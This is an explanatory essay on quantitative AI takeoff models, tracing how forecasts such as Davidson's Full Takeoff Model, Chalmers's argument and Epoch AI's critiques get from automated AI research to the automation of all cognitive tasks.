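# How AI takeoff models get from automated AI research to automating all tasks

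## What does a forecast have to assume once AI research is automated?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing part of the work that people do to doing all of it and more. Researchers have built several quantitative models of how long this might take. In most of them, the speed comes from automating AI research, which means that AI systems write code, choose and run experiments, and interpret the results without human researchers. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems, and progress might accelerate until years of advances happened in months. This is usually called an intelligence explosion.

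Companies have already automated part of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that by August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision. They think companies may well automate AI research before most other work because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and brings a competitive advantage, and because AI companies have better data on their own workflows than on anybody else's.

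Most of those reasons are weaker in other kinds of work. Much of a hospital's work is physical, its results can take years to show, and AI companies know little about how hospitals run. So a company could own a system that beats every human AI researcher without anyone having shown that the system can run a hospital, negotiate a treaty or build a factory.

### Four steps

A forecast that begins with automated research and ends with a transformed world contains four steps, and each needs its own support:

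1. AI systems automate AI research.
2. The systems that come out of this research can do essentially every task that needs no physical presence, as well as a human professional can (full cognitive automation).
3. Firms and governments put those systems to work across the economy.
4. Physical production grows under AI direction, and strategic power shifts to whoever controls it.

Spillover occurs when gains in AI's research ability also improve its ability at other tasks. The breadth gap is the extra capability AI needs to go from automating research to automating all cognitive tasks.

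Forecasters often treat the steps as one. Chan and colleagues do so in their introduction, writing that AI systems could "rapidly eclipse human experts across most domains and radically accelerate technological progress". Later in the paper, they separate the steps. They note that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow domains such as cyber operations and mathematics long before they do so generally, which would give society more time to respond. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval.

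The steps don't have to come in order, either. Chan and colleagues also worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A system that is superhuman at hacking but mediocre at medicine might be enough for that, so a state could gain some strategic power before AI can automate all tasks.

### Good's machine and Chalmers's missing premise

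The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In an early version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected science to advance explosively, then the machines to give useful political and economic advice, and then unemployment, as they designed robots to do people's jobs. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

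Good's essay contains all four steps, and they are linked by his baby machine, a learner that people could educate in anything. He therefore never had to explain how skill at designing machines turns into skill at economics. But in a note printed with the essay, the editor suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, such as psychical research, because they can draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

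*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated to 1965) makes the famous version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the explosion follows. The step from all intellectual work to machine design is safe because the first includes the second. Current models go from a system that is better at AI research to one that is better at everything, which doesn't follow from logic alone. Good didn't need to assume spillover from AI research to other tasks, because his definition already covered all intellectual work, but his argument starts only once somebody has built such a machine.

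A forecast that starts from a narrow capacity, such as AI research, has to assume that other capacities will rise with it. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this premise in *The Singularity* (2010), where he wanted an argument that would still work for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. He replaced intelligence, which plays both roles in Good's argument, with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it again. H is some capacity that people care about, and the argument has to assume that it rises with G. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is a specific reasoning ability. He summarized the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation", where manifestation means that people and machines go on to use the capacities they have, with no disaster,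 ban or loss of interest to stop them.

Chalmers required only a weak correlation between G and H. On his definition, G "loosely tracks" H if, for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. The definition leaves open how high that is, but a forecaster who wants dates has to specify it. In Chalmers's illustration, G has to rise a hundredfold to get far beyond human levels, and H gets there only after G has risen a thousandfold. If each generation of AI doubles G, G reaches that level after about seven generations and H after about ten, which leaves a breadth gap of about three generations.

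Chalmers also described how the premise could fail. He supposed that programming ability might explode without much change in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He called this kind of failure a "correlation obstacle" and considered it an open question how strongly such abilities correlate. He suspected that enough of them would correlate to make any explosion interesting, and he thought a choice by people or machines to stop was a more likely obstacle.

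He also answered this obstacle by arguing that a system does not need H itself if it can build another system that has it. An AI that is good at AI research but bad at diplomacy might still train one that is good at diplomacy. This makes spillover much more plausible, but the builder also needs feedback on whether its attempts work. Chan and colleagues observe that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn quickly whether they succeeded. AI research offers similarly fast feedback. In biology, they suggest, advances might depend more on real-world tests that are slower, noisier or more expensive. Training a treaty negotiator would be harder still, because there are few treaties to learn from and people dispute for decades which ones were good.

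Uneven skill could also weaken the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant described "model spikiness", the tendency of current models to excel in some domains, such as mathematics, and be much weaker in others, such as creative writing. The paper also presents the argument that uniformly capable models could improve themselves along every necessary dimension at once, while uneven ones would get stuck in the domains they handle badly. If that is right, models need some breadth of skill before an intelligence explosion can start.

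Some critics of the intelligence explosion do not dispute the correlation. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reads Good as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines, and notes that Chalmers's version may not need it. He then grants the concept for the sake of argument and disputes the growth rates instead, arguing that good ideas become harder to find. This is a serious objection to the speed of the loop, but it leaves open whether a fast loop in AI research would also improve other skills.

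### The shared vocabulary

Modellers who put numbers on these steps draw on a small set of terms.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson treats it as the quantity that determines how capable an AI system is. In his example, one arithmetic operation used in training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A company that doubled its training computation and switched from 2020 to 2025 software would then have twenty times the effective compute. Modellers count such increases in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, so a ten-thousandfold increase is four orders of magnitude.

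Returns to research, written *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If a field has spent 1,000 researcher-years and the next 1,000 double its efficiency twice, *r* is 2. A fully automated research loop speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. *r* describes how fast software improves, but not which tasks it improves at.

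The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. A clinic that gets unlimited diagnoses but no extra surgeons will perform few additional operations, so the elasticity between diagnosis and surgery is low. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output, however much the other tasks produce.

The last distinction is between being able to do a task and being deployed to do it. For example, a system might read scans as well as a radiologist in a country where no hospital may use it. In Davidson's terms, AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations that made it a priority could profitably adapt their work to use AI within a year. It can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who now does the work. Neither term implies that anyone has actually replaced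 those workers.

Davidson roughly estimates that AI able to readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, but only if firms used it wherever it was profitable. A slide deck on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed" for this reason. Davidson's simulation models what AI could readily do, and he lists ignoring the lag between developing and deploying AI as one of its limitations.

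### Where a model can hold the assumption

A modeller who starts from automated AI research and wants to end with AI that can do every task has to assume that gains from the research spill over to other tasks. That assumption can enter the model in three places.

In a threshold model, the modeller sets one level of capability at which AI automates research and a higher one at which it can do every cognitive task. The distance between them is the breadth gap. In Davidson's framework, the gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them, and he assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than the rest. *AI 2027* uses a series of named milestones instead of a single gap. Readers who disagree with a threshold can change it and see how the dates move. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude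 a year, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two years to cross and a gap of four takes four years. If automated research triples that rate, the same gaps take eight and sixteen months. A forecaster who expects automated research to speed up progress greatly can therefore assume a wide breadth gap and still predict a short takeoff.

The assumption is harder to notice when it is built into the definition of capability. If a model has a single variable for how good AI is, raising that variable raises every skill together. In Chalmers's terms, G and H have become the same quantity, so the model has no separate number for how they relate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with an explicitly narrow system that can substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. Its model then tracks doublings of software, counting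 a new capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. The output that feeds the loop is research, so a series of doublings implies much more AI research but leaves open how much better the systems have become at law or medicine.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) makes the related point that the growing quantity in several recent models is computational efficiency, which lets a fixed stock of chips do the work of more and more AI researchers. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he adds that modelling it is not the same as modelling an intelligence explosion. The distinction also matters for automating all tasks, because running a million copies of a system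 that cannot negotiate a treaty does not give it that ability. Measuring intelligence directly is difficult too. Chalmers noted that for any scale on which the explosion argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Economists tend to place the assumption in the links between sectors. Their models can give AI research, other research and the production of goods separate sets of tasks. Better AI then raises a sector's output only as far as it can do that sector's tasks and as far as the elasticity of substitution allows. If the tasks AI could not do were essential, it could improve enormously at research while the wider economy barely changed. The modeller still has to specify which tasks AI takes over in each sector and when, and assuming that it takes over many tasks early builds in as much spillover as assuming a low threshold does.

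One model can use all three. Open Philanthropy's framework measures capability by effective compute alone, sets thresholds on that scale for automating different shares of tasks, and uses elasticities to estimate how automation affects research and GDP. The single measure of capability limits which views a sceptic can represent by changing the inputs. Suppose AI researchers keep finding algorithms that help with AI research but do little for anything else. Widening the gap between the thresholds would not represent this case, because every algorithmic gain would still count as effective compute for all tasks, and the wider gap would just take longer to close.

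## How does the Full Takeoff Model get from research tasks to all cognitive tasks?

The Full Takeoff Model is the simulation at the centre of Open Philanthropy's framework. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses it to estimate the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can readily automate all of them. He places research tasks and all other cognitive tasks on one scale of effective compute, with research tasks a little lower. AI can therefore automate research first, and automated research then quickly supplies the somewhat greater effective compute needed for everything else.

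The model extends Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI training with biological systems to estimate how much computation human-level AI would take. Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates, but in Davidson's model they improve faster as investment grows and AI does more of the research.

### Effective compute and the share of tasks

The model starts from the largest training run in the world at any given time. Its effective compute is a product of three things:

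effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson measures the result in 2020 terms, as the number of arithmetic operations the same training would have taken with 2020 algorithms.

He then assigns a share of tasks to each level of effective compute. His best guess is that AI needs 10³² operations to perform 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ to perform all of them. This gap is four orders of magnitude, and he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. He calls AI at the upper threshold AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning one system, or many together, that can do virtually every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

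The upper threshold, 10³⁶ operations, is more than eleven orders of magnitude above the largest public training run of mid-2022, which Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts at about 3 × 10²⁴. He started from Cotra's median of 10³⁵ for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, and added one order of magnitude because doing every cognitive task is harder. He doesn't expect anyone to carry out 10³⁶ physical operations, since better algorithms would reduce the number needed.

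Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. He admits that starting the count at 20% is fairly arbitrary, but one-off successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

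Davidson interpolates between 20% and 100%. For example, if the shares were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each further order of magnitude would add 20 percentage points, and AI would reach 40% at 10³³ and 60% at 10³⁴. The model tracks only the share of tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI masters law before medicine.

### How automated tasks speed up the next round

Three production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output, do most of the work. One covers goods and services, one covers research on chips, and one covers research on software. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a page on the model's website, each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a measure of general productivity. The simulation then repeats a cycle:

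1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It looks up how many tasks AI can now do.
3. It divides people, equipment and computing power among the three kinds of production.
4. It calculates the new GDP, the new chips and the new software, which together set the effective compute for the next cycle.

All three functions have a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that replacing one task with another is equally easy whatever the mix of tasks. Davidson sets it below 1, so scarce tasks hold back the total more and more as the others become plentiful. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version with many equally important tasks. Suppose AI has automated a share *x* of them. If AI produces *A* on each automated task and people produce *H* on each of the others, total output is

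Y = [x·A^ρ + (1 − x)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) controls how much the scarce tasks limit total output. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. When AI automates a share x of tasks, people move to the remaining tasks, and their output on each rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI's output on each of its tasks rises by the same factor, so does total output. If AI's output on its tasks grew without limit, the term for those tasks in the production function would shrink to zero, because ρ is negative, and total output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8.

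The same formula applies to research. More research output means better chips and better software, with diminishing returns. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending has led to roughly five doublings of computation per dollar but only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, though he calls the software estimate shaky.

Equipment limits how much AI can speed up research and production. The full model reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, the computing power used for experiments plays this role. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment could raise GDP about sixfold but speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

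Davidson assumes that governments and companies "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that investment then grows much faster. He sets these growth rates himself, which he lists as a weakness. *GATE* (2025), a later model that also maps effective compute to automated tasks, makes investment respond to the economic results.

### Two automation schedules

The model keeps one automation schedule for goods and services and another for research. Both depend on the same training run, but the research schedule has lower thresholds. The research schedule covers research on chips as well as software. Davidson doesn't model AI automating research in other fields, such as medicine.

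One parameter sets how much easier research tasks are to automate than tasks in the general economy. Davidson describes the research thresholds as "slightly lower", and gives the example that AI able to automate 20% of tasks in the general economy may already have automated 40% of research tasks. In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he treats 40% as a somewhat aggressive guess and 20%, which gives research no head start, as a conservative one. He expects AI research to go about 1.8 times as fast at 40% and 1.3 times as fast at 20%. Both speedups are close to the formula's minimums of 1.67 and 1.25, which assume that AI only keeps pace with the people it replaces.

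A head start of this size makes the breadth gap small. With the even spacing used above, moving from 20% to 40% takes ten times as much effective compute, so research tasks would need about a tenth of the effective compute that other tasks do. AI would be able to do all AI research at 10³⁵ operations and all cognitive work at 10³⁶.

In the model, AI would also move quickly from automating all research tasks to automating all cognitive tasks. In the median results, a year before AI can readily automate everything, software efficiency doubles every 0.2 years and computation per dollar every 0.3 years. Together they add about two and a half orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of one order of magnitude would take about five months to cross, even if spending on training stays flat. This calculation is rough because each median comes from a different simulation run.

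In Davidson's published tests, allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate cuts the median takeoff from about four years to about three. He ranks this parameter fifth in importance for takeoff speed, behind the thresholds for AGI, the size of the gap, the difficulty of running research in parallel and the returns to software research.

In this model, lowering the research thresholds while keeping the threshold for all cognitive tasks fixed makes full cognitive automation arrive sooner, because AI research speeds up earlier. Lowering them is therefore the wrong way to represent a doubt that research skill spills over to other skills. A reader with that doubt would have to raise the threshold for all cognitive tasks and leave the research thresholds alone. Widening the larger gap between 20% and 100% automation has a similar effect. If the AGI threshold is fixed, a wider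 gap means a slower takeoff but an earlier AGI, because weaker systems arrive sooner and help with the research.

Davidson's reasons for expecting AI companies to use AI in their own research early are mostly about deployment. Research on AI and chips isn't customer-facing, so he expects fewer regulations and less distrust. These are good reasons to expect less delay, but the parameter is about how capable AI has to be. He comes closer to supporting the parameter in his post, where he lists what makes a task easier for AI, including plentiful training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes that do little damage. Much of the coding in AI research fits that description, though choosing which experiment to run fits it less well.

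Some forecasters would set the head start near zero. Epoch AI argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of a researcher's work depends on abilities such as acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks, and that an AI able to do the whole job could do most other jobs too.

### Two clocks

Because there are two schedules, takeoff can be measured as the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy, or from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research. In his post, Davidson gives about a 50% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years by the first measure and about 30% by the second. Both figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

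He has the same future in mind in both cases. By the time AI has automated 20% of the economy, it has automated more than 20% of AI research, so progress is already fast. Measuring from research automation starts the count earlier, when people still do nearly all the work, so it includes some slow years that measuring from economic automation leaves out.

These are Davidson's personal probabilities. He also did a Monte Carlo analysis, running the simulation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain parameters. He threw out and redrew combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website where anyone can change the parameters and see the results. The website's medians differ a little from the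 report's.

| Estimate | Takeoff, whole economy | Takeoff, research tasks | AI can automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run with best-guess parameters | about 5 years | — | 2044 |
| Monte Carlo median in the report | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 2043 |
| Monte Carlo median on the model's website | 3.6 years | — | 2045 |
| Monte Carlo median with a much lower AGI threshold (about 10³¹) | 1.7 years | 3.7 years | 2033 |
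| Davidson's personal median | 3 years | 5 years | — |

Davidson's personal medians are close to the simulated ones partly because two of his adjustments offset each other. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance that takeoff takes less than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the simulation can't represent. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for delays in deploying AI and gathering data.

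Comparing the two clocks gives only a hint about the breadth gap, because neither runs from full automation of research to full automation of cognitive work. The median research clock is 1.4 years longer than the economy clock, which suggests that research reaches 20% well ahead of the economy but reaches 100% only a little ahead. The lead shrinks because automation moves much faster in the later part of the scale.

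AI's help with research accounts for a lot of this speed. In the best-guess scenario, the simulated takeoff takes about 12 years when people do all the research and about 5 when AI contributes. AI would eventually reach all cognitive tasks even at the slower pace, so the feedback loop only changes when that happens. Whether research skill carries over to other tasks depends on Davidson's choice to put all tasks on one scale.

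### How big is the gap between 20% and 100%?

Davidson calls the evidence on the gap weak, and it points in both directions. One argument for a small gap compares human and chimpanzee brains. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and perhaps chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human tasks even if evolution had selected them for it. Training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes about ten times the computation, so the gap would be only one order of magnitude.

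Variation in brain size and IQ among people leads to a similar figure. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. About 24 successive 10% increases would make a brain ten times as large and add about 110 points, which he compares to going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. A tenfold larger model would need about a hundred times the training computation, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. He calls the extrapolation heroic, and it does go far beyond the range of human brain sizes.

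His other argument for a small gap is that it's hard to hand over part of a job when the job's tasks depend on one another and one person holds all the context. In his illustration, there are 100 basic tasks, each job needs 90 of them, and AI can't usefully take over part of a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the basic tasks one at a time in random order, it can take over very little work for a long time, and then nearly every job becomes automatable at about the same time. Businesses usually get round this by reorganising their work, but that typically takes decades, and a takeoff of a few years wouldn't leave time for it.

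The argument for a large gap is that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. Computers have long been superhuman at work that rewards memory, speed and endless practice, without being close to doing everything. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, with methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of today's work without being close to automating the rest.

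Davidson used language models to roughly estimate the gap in training computation between easier and harder tasks. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how models in the GPT series would score on a range of tests as they grew, and found that the hardest test would need four to five orders of magnitude more training computation than the easiest. Davidson lowered this to about three to allow for more efficient ways of scaling up, then added two because paid work varies much more than language tests do, for a total of about five. Some tasks might also need training in which the model works for weeks before getting feedback, which could widen the gap further.

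Davidson concedes in his post that most of the evidence for a small gap, especially the comparisons of brains, ignores comparative advantage because it assumes that "intelligence is on a one-dimensional spectrum". For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, but somebody with an IQ of 45 can't do so in their head. The brain comparisons therefore provide very little evidence about breadth, which depends on how unevenly abilities develop. Davidson still gives them some weight, scoring the evidence from human brains at 3 and from animal brains at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. He scores the differences between domains and the difficulty of partial automation at 4 each.

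The argument about partial automation doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, so the concession doesn't undermine it. But the argument looks weaker now than it did in 2023, at least for AI research. If Anthropic's systems do complete 26% of its research, as the company reported, then a company that controls its own workflows can hand over part of the work, though a hospital might find this much harder.

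### What one scale leaves out

Scott Alexander noted in his Astral Codex Ten review that the model ranks all current and future AIs on a one-dimensional scale. Davidson's concession about the brain evidence therefore also applies to his own model. The model can represent uneven ability by spreading tasks out along the scale, but the order of the tasks stays fixed, whatever AI companies choose to work on.

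Training data is one reason the order might change. Davidson lists the model's omission of data as a limitation, and suggests that a fuller framework would combine computation and data into one gap, which developers could cross with more of either. He notes that the amount of high-quality data isn't doubling every one to three years, the way computation was. Data is also unevenly spread, since AI companies know their own workflows best.

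Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of sudden AI takeoff, raise the opposite objection. They think somebody may find a new kind of AI that makes estimates based on computation irrelevant. Their favourite example is the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which many abilities seem to have appeared at once. If AI developed like that, there would be almost no breadth gap. Davidson thinks the example is limited evidence, because evolution and AI research work differently. He tentatively gives about a 6% chance to a large jump in ability around the human range, where "large" means more than ten years of progress at earlier rates happening at once.

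Alexander also tested how much the conclusions depend on the inputs. The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and he regarded every number as an educated guess at best. Changing the numbers easily moved the dates, but the explosion in software progress was harder to remove. He could remove it by making research very hard to run in parallel, or by making the tasks that AI can't do hold back nearly everything else, though he thought the values required didn't match what economists observe. The feedback loop therefore looks robust to the choice of numbers, but these tests don't check the single scale, because every setting he could choose kept it.

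The model also stops at cognitive work. When Alexander asked why its curves flatten after AGI, Davidson replied that hardware and software approach their limits. He also said he had left out AI designing better robots, which would then build more robots and chips.

### What has happened to the dates

The Monte Carlo medians of 2043 and 2045 depend on progress slowing down. Davidson reports in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* that effective compute in the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade, with about 0.6 from more computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. Starting from 3 × 10²⁴ in mid-2022, the same pace would reach his 20% threshold around 2030 and the AGI threshold around 2034, without any help from AI. That is about ten years earlier than the median simulation.

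He had reasons to expect a slowdown. Companies had been using a growing fraction of the world's AI chips for their largest training runs, and that fraction can't exceed the whole supply. He also assumed that the algorithms relevant to AGI double in efficiency only every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

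Some of the model's early milestones now look late. The model predicted that governments and companies would recognize AI's importance around 2034. Alexander already thought that date was far too conservative in his 2023 review, though he wasn't sure whether the change had happened yet.

Anthropic's 26% is a more direct comparison, though still a loose one. The figure comes from one company's account of its own work, while Davidson's threshold concerns what AI could readily do across all chip and software research, weighted by economic value. Counting back 4.3 years from 2043 puts 20% automation of AI research in the late 2030s, and Anthropic reported passing that share in August 2026. A gap of more than ten years is hard to explain by definitions alone. The thresholds were probably too high, at least for research. On the old trend, a training run in 2026 would use between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ operations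 in 2020 terms, but the best-guess thresholds require about 10³¹ to automate 20% of research, even with the head start of one order of magnitude.

If the research clock did start in August 2026, its median length of 4.3 years would end it in late 2030. The version with the lower AGI threshold, which fits an early start better, would end in spring 2030. But the middle 80% of Davidson's simulations run from 1.6 to 14.6 years, which would put the end anywhere from 2028 to 2041.

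None of this changes the other schedule by itself. Anthropic measured its own research, so its figure is evidence that research tasks sit lower on the scale than Davidson thought, but it doesn't show where the rest of the economy's tasks sit. Lowering every threshold by the same amount would keep his short breadth gap and bring full cognitive automation forward by years. If only the research thresholds were too high, AI could finish automating AI research while still several orders of magnitude short of doing everything else.

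## Could the wider economy be automated before AI research?

AI might automate much of the ordinary economy before it can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued for this order in a 2025 post on where AI's value will come from. They were responding to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expect many of AI's greatest benefits to come through research.

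Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that only automated research, but automated all of it, would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think people would gain more by using AI for everything else. They argue that research contributes less to growth than most people assume, that automated AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments, and that research requires such broad abilities that an AI able to do it could already do most other jobs. The first two arguments concern how much anyone would gain by automating research early, while the third concerns what AI can do first.

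### How much does research add to growth?

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that publicly funded research added a similar amount, so research accounts for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, buildings and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

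They then compare using AI to automate labour in general with using it to automate research. In the US, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they think 1% more research raises it by only about a fifth as much. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that automating the work the economy spends the most on would create the most economic value.

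These figures show where most of the value is, but the first AI workers might still raise output more in research. Suppose a country acquires AI workers equal to 5% of its workforce. If it spreads them over every job, output rises by about 3%. If it puts them all into research, the research workforce doubles and output eventually rises by about 9%. With AI workers equal to the whole human workforce, the same figures give gains of about 52% from spreading them out and 44% from research. This rough calculation ignores the extra laboratories needed and the years that research takes to pay off. Still, it suggests that AI labour could be better used in research while it's scarce and in general work once it's plentiful.

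Erdil and Barnett argue that companies have less reason than society does to use AI for research, because most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it. But AI companies benefit directly from better AI, because they sell it and compete on it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reply in *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario, that most of AI's value may well eventually come from uses other than research, but that automating research would still quickly unlock huge capabilities. Past growth is weak evidence about this because earlier inventions couldn't do research themselves.

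### Would automated researchers run out of computing power?

To improve algorithms, researchers need data from experiments, and AI experiments need chips. If researchers' effort were the only input, Erdil and Barnett would consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not. Among the software fields that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that experiments matter, though it doesn't show how well extra research effort could replace experiments.

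That depends on the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power, and they know of no good estimate of it for AI. They instead use 0.7, an estimate of how easily US manufacturers replace workers with equipment. At that value, they say, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The formula in the Full Takeoff Model shows why. If researchers and chips have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.7 means that even an unlimited number of researchers on a fixed stock of chips would speed up research only about five times.

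A factory isn't much like an AI company. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is poor and that an elasticity of 1 or more is possible. They point out that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated a lot of research work by early 2025 without dramatic acceleration. This argument would be more convincing if the tools had taken over whole research projects by then.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments limit progress, but think the returns to research, *r*, would still stay well above 1. They argue that most estimates of *r* measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and so leave out abilities that the old algorithms would never have reached with any amount of compute. They also expect AI to choose better experiments than people do, and experiments twice as valuable would yield twice the progress from the same chips.

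If Erdil and Barnett are right about chips, a company that automated AI research early would make only limited progress before it needed many more chips. Producing chips more quickly would require using AI throughout the semiconductor industry and probably in the industries that supply it. AI would then have to spread through much of the economy before AI progress could speed up dramatically.

### Does an AI researcher need to be good at everything?

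The third argument matters most for the breadth gap. Erdil and Barnett illustrate it with medical scientists, using a list of 14 tasks from O*NET, a US survey of occupations. They judged that only six of the tasks, such as writing articles and grant applications, need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks, which also include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also asked the language model GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. They concluded that much of research needs more than reasoning, so AI will probably automate a lot of routine work before it fully takes over science.

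This is good evidence about medicine, but AI researchers don't do physical lab work like preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 anything physical in scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than anything digital. If so, AI research could advance well ahead of laboratory science.

The argument still applies to the general abilities that AI research depends on, such as pursuing a project for months, noticing when it's going wrong, working with other people and using whatever software the job needs. These abilities are also useful to accountants and project managers. If AI masters them last, it will become able to do all of AI research at about the same time as most other office work.

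Splitting AI research into tasks would test this more directly. Epoch AI has published a first attempt, which rates how far current AI automates each of over sixty tasks in six categories, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are the staff's own judgements. But if the lowest-rated tasks were those that need sustained, independent work, that would support Erdil and Barnett. If they instead needed a feel for which AI experiments will work, a system could be good at most office jobs and still be a poor AI researcher, or the other way round.

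Ordinary work isn't always easier for AI than research. About a year after Epoch AI released its economic model, one of its writers estimated how soon AI could do parts of the writer's own job, including moving an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website. An AI web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, moved some of the article but handled the footnotes badly. The writer gave a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and 50% by mid-2028. This is one person's guess about one task, but the task seems no harder than research.

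### Why would AI companies automate their own work first?

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that AI research needs a broad set of abilities, but they still expect AI to automate it early. Much like Chan and colleagues, they argue that AI companies have the incentive and the data to automate it, and that the work is mostly cognitive. They add that coding has been one of the jobs most open to automation so far.

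Incentives favor automating AI research first partly because they affect deployment. Suppose one system becomes able to do AI research and accountancy in the same month. Its developer could put it to work on research the next day, while accountancy firms might take years to change their procedures. AI research would then change first even if the breadth gap were zero. Incentives can also affect what AI learns, because a company that wants an automated researcher will build training tasks for one, and the data makes those tasks easier to build.

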